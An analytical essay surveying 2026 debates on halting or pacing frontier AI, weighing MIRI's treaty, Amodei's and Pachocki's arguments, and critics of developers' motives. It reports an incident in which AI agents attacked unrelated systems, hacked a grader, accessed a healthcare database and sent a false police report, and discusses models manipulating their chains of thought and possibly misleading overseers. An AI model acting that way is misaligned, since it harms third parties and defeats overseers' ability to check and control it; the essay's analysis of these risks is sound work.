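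AI companies are under similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The Volkswagen case is especially relevant to AI because regulators relied on a test that the cars could detect. Volkswagen had to write software for this, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

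Two survivors are not enough to show that companies usually benefit from cutting corners. OceanGate cut corners too, and it lost its submersible and its chief executive. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for more than a year and a half, and the company lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, though the pandemic contributed. The examples show only that a reckless company can stay in the race.

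The incentives also differ. Volkswagen's managers could profit from pollution that mostly harmed other people, and Boeing's managers survived the crashes. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the people who built it, so an executive who fully believed in the danger would have a selfish reason to stop. The comparison therefore works best for executives who doubt the danger or think stopping alone would not save them. The comparison also understates the problem in one way, because courts and regulators punished Volkswagen and Boeing afterwards, and nobody would be left to punish an AI company after human extinction.

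### A halt enforced by governments

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues for a law that applies everywhere, with penalties that people can foresee and avoid. He and Soares don't ask one company to behave better. Yudkowsky argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If one country banned the research, a data centre in another could still produce the superintelligence that kills everyone. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay the deaths, not prevent 5% of them. He also says that unlawful violence against a company or researcher would achieve nothing, because others would carry on.

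MIRI has drafted a treaty to do this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt dangerous advances while people keep using current, safe AI. The United States and China would sign first. The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main terms:

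- Signatories would report any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP to an international technical body, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve it.
- They would ban post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP and all training above $10^{24}$. By 2025 about 30 models had already used more than ten times the higher limit.
- They would move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
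- They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- If sanctions and other methods failed, they could use targeted cyber or military action against a facility that was developing superintelligence.

Chips are easier to monitor than software because a handful of companies design and make most of them. Research is harder to monitor, since a better training method can start as an idea in one person's head. Military enforcement could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent. MIRI replies that frightened states might attack anyway, and that agreed rules would give them alternatives. It does not expect governments to adopt the treaty at once, and suggests they begin with joint commitments and limited information sharing.

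The draft is meant to last until AI development can proceed without these risks, but Yudkowsky and Soares have trouble saying when that would be. If three hundred years of theory would probably give the wrong answer, a halt of twenty or fifty years would keep people alive while it lasted but would not make superintelligence safe to build.

Some others who want a halt would accept less. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, though, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He compares it to driving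 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough and the driver has to stop.

### What would change their minds

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, call the book's argument unfalsifiable. Their complaint is partly fair, because no experiment run Before can refute a prediction about what happens only After.

In the discussion of his post, Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the other side's expectations. One commenter who shared the book's worries said that either of two results would make the companies' case more plausible, but probably would not reverse the overall conclusion. The first was models almost never failing safety tests that are within their abilities, for example by deleting a user's code or lying in their chain of thought. The second was researchers fully explaining the workings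 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Another commenter objected to the first test because researchers who aim for zero failures may mistake every fall in the failure rate for progress.

The supplement's account of a mature science suggests a better test. Before training a new model, researchers could publish detailed predictions of how its goals and reasoning will differ from those of the previous model, and then check them. If the predictions kept coming true, including for large jumps in capability, it would be much harder to call the field alchemy. Yudkowsky could still say that the final jump is different, but he would be arguing against a theory with a good record. He makes this kind of argument when he points out that Newton's laws fail near the speed of light.

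## The developers' case for building carefully at the frontier

Some leaders of frontier developers now accept much of this criticism. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough. Six days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI had to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Both still want their companies at the frontier, because they think others would build powerful AI anyway and that how well it goes depends on how its builders behave.

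### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of an AI disaster depend on what developers and governments do. People used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if those odds were fixed. Whether a criminal can use a model to attack a power grid depends on which safeguards its developer built and how well it tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risk to zero but thinks the right choices could make it very small. He estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%, so his argument requires those choices to make a big difference.

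Amodei also thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract staff, which gives rivals a reason to adopt similar practices. He calls this a race to the top, and stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

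Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Suppose X is publishing a report on how people could misuse each new model. A rival that loses five good engineers over it has a reason to publish such reports too, even if its managers don't care about misuse. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

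This is plausible, but the evidence is one chief executive's experience of recruiting, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism should also work best for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can copy easily. A candidate can easily find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it gives its monitors enough computing power. And if the most safety-minded candidates all choose Anthropic, its rivals have fewer people arguing for these practices from the inside.

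OpenAI's release of internal data in November 2026 fits the theory. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's measurements of how well its models predict text, although they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures mattered more, and linked to Amodei's call for them. But he seems to have been responding to an argument rather than to the loss of recruits.

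Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A company that leads the field has more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds the field up. To see how the two effects compare, suppose that Anthropic's example cuts the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, and that each extra year of preparation would cut it by 10%. If Anthropic's presence also brings dangerous AI forward by $n$ years, the risk becomes

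$$\frac{0.75}{0.9^{\,n}}$$

times what it would have been without the company. This is below 1, meaning that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, as long as $n$ is less than about 2.7 years. Nobody has measured either effect, so a company can sincerely believe that it does more good than harm without being able to show it.

In a footnote, Amodei says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. A developer worried about speeding up the field could therefore choose to stay a little behind the leader and keep some of its influence. Amodei prefers to lead, and says Anthropic's record, despite many mistakes, supports the strategy.

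### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and wants pacing now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can misbehave in ways worth studying, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

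In January 2026, Amodei favoured limited rules in *The Adolescence of Technology* and said that much stronger action would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September, two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader scoring it.

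The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if this one had happened at its own company.

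Under pacing, as he defines it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or the world to lose the benefits, and he believes that people can build AI safely.

His account of 2023 is only partly convincing. Weak models may have been poor subjects for experiments on deception, but governments and companies could have spent the time setting up the outside evaluators and shared standards he now wants, without needing a deceptive model. He could fairly reply that few governments would have acted before anything had gone wrong.

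### OpenAI's chief scientist and its executives

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives the most technical version of the developers' case. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do its assigned task) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to manipulate it). He considers value alignment more important in the long run and says neither of the two main ways of training for it is reliable.

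One way to make a model behave well is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This often works, but it depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of their training. The other way is to build on good patterns of thought the model learned in pre-training. If developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

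OpenAI has mainly relied on reading models' chains of thought to catch such failures, but Pachocki says it can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise, and this makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve sufficiently faster than intelligence.

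He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he isn't saying the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate. What he thinks OpenAI must do to keep up may therefore differ from what he thinks the field should do collectively. Two days after his essay, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, according to OpenAI, its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day of work its human researchers did.

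OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. They think AI gives people more power through science, medicine and defence against cyberattacks, and that competition between developers helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also write that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about superintelligence and concludes that nobody should build it. Altman and Brockman instead propose limits that developers can relax as safety methods and human abilities improve.

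Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since a rule can be strict and still change. But a limit that rises with confidence in safety is only as strict as the people who judge that confidence, and Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check whether labs were following the rules.

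According to Reece, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should become. A slower pace would give researchers time to find a solution. But if some systems are beyond human control even when they are aligned, more time may not be enough, and developers would also need to limit how intelligent AI becomes.

### Google DeepMind, SpaceX and Meta

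Google DeepMind's leaders have been more guarded. Its co-founder Shane Legg says AI's capabilities must not get ahead of its safety, and that Amodei's proposal is worth considering if people can work out the details. These comments come from 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. The summary also describes an essay in which the Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticise OpenAI for a worrying fall in the transparency of Astra's reasoning. They think competition may weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help. But they say developers can keep building more capable models if they design them to be transparent from the start.

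According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Demis Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, supported Amodei's call more cautiously than Altman or Elon Musk did. In July 2026 Hassabis had proposed an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). By October he was telling the *Wall Street Journal* that it would be completely wrong to regulate something people don't yet fully understand, because bad regulation does more harm than none. He also expects artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities, within two to three years, according to a Chinese-language article on the interview (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). His two positions on regulation are compatible if the standards body mainly tests models. But if regulators have to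 wait until people understand AI, and AI gets harder to understand as it improves, they may wait until it is too late.

Musk, whose company SpaceX has its own AI division, also responded favourably to Amodei's essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). But he is much less hopeful than Altman and Brockman about people staying in charge. He recently repeated his view that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, according to a news report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Being Against Handoverism*. Musk has also backed technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people could keep some advantage. If he is right, people would not control superintelligence however carefully it was built, though careful building might determine how well it treats them.

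Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave another reason for building superintelligence in a public letter in July 2025. He wanted to put it in the hands of individuals, and criticised others in the industry for wanting to direct it centrally towards automating work. He acknowledged it would raise new safety concerns, and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. The letter predates the events that changed Amodei's mind. Zuckerberg's aim also differs from Amodei's, since wide access to a powerful model does not in itself make rivals safer.

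### Whether researchers need frontier models

One reason for continuing to build frontier models before a safety problem is solved is that researchers need advanced models to study it. The history of the field gives this some support. Pachocki says progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was key to training early AI assistants, and nobody could monitor a chain of thought until models reasoned in writing.

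However, this doesn't mean developers need to train the next model. If current models are an almost endless gold mine, as Amodei puts it, researchers could keep studying them for years. Not every company needs its own frontier model for this research either, since developers could give outside researchers access to existing ones.

Developers can reply that each generation of models fails in new ways. Researchers learn little about a model that can recognise a test by studying one that cannot. If developers stopped at today's models, they might solve today's problems and still be unprepared for the next ones. This is a good argument for building stronger models eventually, and perhaps for doing so in small steps, but it would also justify building every later model, including the first one capable of escaping human control, because researchers would always learn something new from the next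 one.

How much a developer learns from each release therefore depends on how smoothly AI improves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes this point about ChatGPT, which some researchers saw as a chance to learn and others as a setback, depending on whether they expected continuous progress or sudden jumps. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the last jump to be the one that matters. Amodei takes a position somewhere in between, wanting to learn from models that are dangerous enough to be informative and to slow down before the point where a mistake would be catastrophic. This requires developers to recognise that point in advance, but Pachocki says it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a model is.

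### Using AI to do alignment research

Pachocki's first priority for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. He doubts that people without help from more powerful AI will soon develop a good theory of how training carries over to new situations. An automated researcher might propose a training method, try it on small models, look for cases where it fails, and revise it. Thousands of copies could do this at once. If the method passed its tests, OpenAI would use it on the next model, which could then do better alignment research. The company would try to keep people involved in each round.

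*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese site Huxiu, objects, as Yampolskiy does, that such a plan is circular. It concedes that scientists have often used tools before they could explain them. But a misaligned AI doing research might have a reason to mislead the people relying on it, which an early telescope could not, especially when its job is to design the training of its own successor.

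Automating alignment research may also leave less time for it, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *An Alien Mind*, a reply to Pachocki's essay of the same name, that the automated alignment researcher and recursive self-improvement look like very similar technical goals. If the same system doubles the speed of both kinds of work, alignment researchers work twice as fast but have half as much time, so they get no more done.

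The balance could easily be worse than that. Pachocki says that current training improves abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. It is easier to measure a model's coding ability than its values in new situations. So an automated researcher might become good at making models more capable well before it became good at making them trustworthy.

A developer could respond by deciding what the automated researchers work on. It could give alignment most of the computing power. It could also delay using a new model to improve other models, as Anthropic has begun to do for 14 days at a time. OpenAI already makes such choices. Pachocki says it could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this a lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer models that are better at mathematics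 or medicine and worse at improving themselves, but he thinks competition pushes companies the other way.

### Who checks the AI's alignment research

Even if an AI produces a promising method, someone has to decide whether it works. When an AI writes a mathematical proof, people or a small, trusted program can check each step, so it doesn't matter whether the AI was honest. A claim that a training method will keep a future model honest can't be checked this way, because the only available evidence is experiments on weaker models, and the AI may have designed those experiments too.

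Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people who check an AI researcher's work to an eight-year-old choosing between adult job candidates, some of whom are manipulative. The child can ask questions but cannot tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. The first possible solution in the post is to read an AI's aims directly from its network, as if the child could read minds. People could then check what the AI researcher was trying to do without having to judge its work, but they cannot yet read its aims reliably.

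Another possibility is to have AI systems check one another. Boaz Barak, who doubts that the first serious failure will come without warning, wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, with aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones and keeping them too weak to endanger the world. But this plan depends on already having aligned systems, and a monitor trained in the same way as the AI doing the research may share its flaws. A developer could reduce this danger by using monitors that are older, come from other companies, or were trained differently. It could also plant errors to see whether the monitors catch them, though this tests only for mistakes that people have thought of.

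According to Mowshowitz, Barak himself thinks people will lose control on the current path. Barak's plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he says he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that the labs have no real plan beyond gradually improving their present methods and hoping for the best. The evaluation group Apollo Research is concerned that companies may hand so much of the work to AI that people are no longer meaningfully in charge, and it wants governments to require reports on how much of AI research is automated. The alignment researcher Jan Leike denies that he supports handing control to AI, but a company could lose control of its research unintentionally, by approving more work than its staff can understand.

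The plan is most convincing for parts of the problem where a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as finding a security hole or a planted fault in a model. Automated researchers could save a lot of time on those parts, even if nobody trusted them. The plan is least convincing for value alignment, which Pachocki considers the most important part.

### What happens if one company stops

The third reason for carrying on is that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to someone else. OpenAI has made a version of this argument since 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They favored building superintelligence because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought that trying to stop anyone from creating it would be risky and difficult. Amodei adds that if companies in democracies don't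 build powerful AI, they leave it to authoritarian governments.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people need them for defence. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and he thinks defenders have only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models before attackers have models as good. He expects that people will later need aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act.

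In *The Race to What?*, the writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he says Amodei asserts more than he shows about the danger of a Chinese lead. In his view, it isn't clear which capabilities such a lead would cover, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would give a country military dominance over one with more factories and energy. And if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those advantages, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

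His last question is the hardest for a developer that admits alignment is unsolved. The best reply is that a careful winner only has to be safer than the alternative. If a careful company had a 15% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and its likely replacement had a 25% chance, people would be better off if the careful one stayed in front. But the comparison has to include how racing affects the careful company's own risk. If the company had to cut so many corners to stay ahead that its risk rose to 30%, people would be better off if it dropped out, as long as that didn't make the replacement more reckless.

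虎嗅网 calls Pachocki's point about defence a standard arms-race argument. It says that someone who argues both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can only deliver the first. Pachocki does say that the need for defence must not excuse recklessness, and that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. But defence justifies less than he suggests, because companies can use existing models to find and repair weak software, and they need a stronger model only if attackers are likely to get one. 虎嗅网 also warns that a general slowdown could mean that a company or country that is behind never catches up. Rivals therefore have a reason to distrust the proposal even if the leaders are sincere.

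Every developer can also believe that it is the responsible one. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that they have to stay at the frontier to influence how AI turns out, but they cannot both be the more careful of the two. A company's confidence that it is the responsible one is poor evidence, because the company would be just as confident if it were wrong.

Fear of losing the lead gives a developer reason not to stop alone, but much less reason to reject a joint halt. OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems before going further. Amodei opposes even a general halt and warns that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments were complying with any agreement.

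## The case that developers' warnings are self-serving or misplaced

Critics make two different complaints about the developers' warnings. The first is that a company benefits from calling its own product dangerous, because the warning advertises the product and gives the company a say in the rules. This could be true even if the danger is real. The second is that, although people could lose control of AI, weak institutions deserve more of the attention.

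Someone can distrust AI developers completely and still believe their warnings. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five developers to stop them from building more advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes company leaders' estimates of catastrophe and then states, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

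### What a company could gain

When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the US midterm elections were less than two months away. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres' environmental effects, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or AI in warfare, where she pointed out that AI systems already kill people.

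Hacking is a poor example because Amodei's essay drew attention to a hacking incident. But Shoker is right that a company can talk about human extinction without having to defend what its customers do with its products today.

A warning can also work as advertising, since a model that could endanger humanity must be very capable. This works best when the warning is vague, because details can make the developer look careless as well as powerful. According to the nonprofits, for example, OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into another company's platform.

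The most common accusation in Washington is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Suppose every developer had to spend $50 million a year on outside evaluations. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $100 million in revenue would spend half. The rule would protect the large company from the startup even if it also made the public safer. Exempting small developers would remove most of this advantage, so it matters whether a company that asks for such a rule also asks for that exemption.

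Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that the venture capitalists David Sacks, who advises President Trump, and Bill Gurley think a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead in place. That would require the slowdown to bind their followers too, or the followers would catch up. Olson also describes how a slowdown could benefit the leading labs more directly. Few people expect China to join a voluntary slowdown, so the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Some American companies use these models to save money, so restricting them would remove a cheap competitor to the leading labs.

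### Karpf's reply to Amodei

Karpf, who has spent years critiquing tech executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, shared rules for labs in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf argues that all of these would benefit Anthropic as Amodei describes them. For example, Amodei wants the government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also argues that Anthropic would revise the proposals if they got in its way.

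Karpf's most detailed objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earned as much, he says, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic, and if they earned a fifth of that, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects a relationship like Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm it paid to audit its accounts, which approved them until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001.

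The argument about pay is weak because it would apply equally to government bank supervisors, who also earn less than bankers and sometimes go on to work for banks. The main difference between those supervisors and an outside evaluator is legal authority, and Karpf's case is much stronger on that point. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei suggested, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

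A developer could reply that legislation takes too long. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The delay is a good reason to begin with voluntary evaluators, but it doesn't refute Karpf's point that they will need legal backing.

### How to tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one

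The timing of the September 2026 warnings is consistent with both self-interest and sincerity. A share sale and an election were close, and a company that issued warnings only for gain would do so when it had something to sell or an election to influence. But the evidence of danger had also changed, which would lead a sincere company to issue warnings even if it had nothing to gain. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon had just publicly resigned over the danger.

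Statements made before OpenAI existed are more useful for judging whether the warnings are marketing. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman writing in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Neither man had OpenAI models to advertise then, so it is hard to believe that they invented the danger to sell a product. But Altman also said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world and that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. He evidently saw a business opportunity in a technology he believed was dangerous.

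The rules a company requests are harder to interpret. A self-interested company would ask for rules it already follows. But a sincere company would also adopt the practices it thought everyone needed and then ask the government to require them, so Karpf's observation about testing and auditing fits both. A company would reveal more by asking for something that hurt it, such as full liability for damage, or evaluators whom the government chooses and who can block a release. Amodei's call to slow down was a partial example, because Anthropic had a lead to lose, but he wanted his rivals to slow down as well.

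Amodei's request on antitrust law is just as ambiguous. He wrote that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies would need that waiver whether they wanted to agree on a safe pace or to compete less. An outside observer could more easily tell which they wanted if the waiver covered only safety and required them to publish what they agreed.

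### What the warnings have cost

Warning about danger is much easier for developers than spending money on it or accepting delay, but the warnings can be used against them, as executives' statements are in the nonprofits' lawsuit. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under a California law against unfair competition and say the companies put public health at risk and disrupt other people's use of their own property, including computers. They also say that dealing with the threat has taken staff and money away from the nonprofits' other work.

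A company will find it harder to argue in court that catastrophe is far-fetched when its chief executive has put the chance at 25%. The plaintiffs also describe AI agents gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, so they might have sued even without the quotations.

The companies have also been sued for proposing to slow down. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported his proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The warnings also put the companies at odds with President Trump, who can do much to help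 or hurt them. ABC News reported that he called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

A warning that harms the speaker is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected the harm. Altman could not have known in 2015 that nonprofits would quote him in court 11 years later. Amodei, however, mentioned the antitrust problem in the essay that led to the subscribers' lawsuit, so he knowingly took that risk. He, Altman and Brockman published more warnings in late November, after the nonprofits had sued, but their earlier statements were already in the complaint, and a few more may have done them little further harm.

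Some lawsuits have little to do with the warnings. Florida and, separately, a group of eight states have sued OpenAI mainly over harm to users, including self-harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They would probably have sued even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. But the eight states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

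### Money spent on politics

Developers also try to shape the rules by paying lobbyists. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. These figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. In the third quarter, the two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight.

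Election spending is far larger. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that hide their donors. The Center thinks the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections and lobbying to fend off strict regulation.

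These totals show that the industry wants influence, but not which rules each company wants. The *Financial Times* report describes efforts to limit regulation, while POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Companies also lobby about data centres and other matters that have little to do with losing control of AI.

A company can also lobby without issuing warnings. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). It was not among the four companies that endorsed a possible pause in September.

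The best evidence of hypocrisy would be a company calling for strict rules in public while lobbying against them in private. Finding it would require comparing each company's public statements with the bills and amendments its lobbyists supported or opposed.

### Why a motive does not settle the matter

A company that profits from a warning may still be telling the truth, so the warning should be checked. If a roofer says a roof is about to collapse, the owner should look at the roof even though the roofer wants the job.

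Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this more precise. If $D$ means that the danger is real and $W$ means that a company warns about it, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not }D)}.$$

A company's selfish motive can make its warning worthless as evidence, but the motive alone is no reason to think the danger less likely than before. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If the company would issue the warning for profit whether or not the danger is real, the listener should still think 10% after hearing it. If the company is twice as likely to issue the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise to about 18%.

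A cynic could argue that developers' warnings should lower the estimate of the danger. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, so a company that openly calls its product deadly may not believe it. But this would explain only the companies' behaviour. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, who want the companies to stop, also say the danger is real. The Hugging Face attack is also no less real because a developer used it to argue for favourable rules.

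People who play down the danger have financial interests too. Sacks, who dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI usually do better when the industry grows quickly. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company should discount reassurance from investors for the same reason.

Developers' motives matter much more in deciding who should write the rules. Even if Amodei is right about the danger, his company has an interest in choosing the remedy that burdens it least. That is a good reason to have someone else design the oversight while still taking his evidence seriously, which is roughly what Karpf recommends.

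### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

The argument that the warnings are misplaced doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), like the developers, call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations can, however capable the models become.

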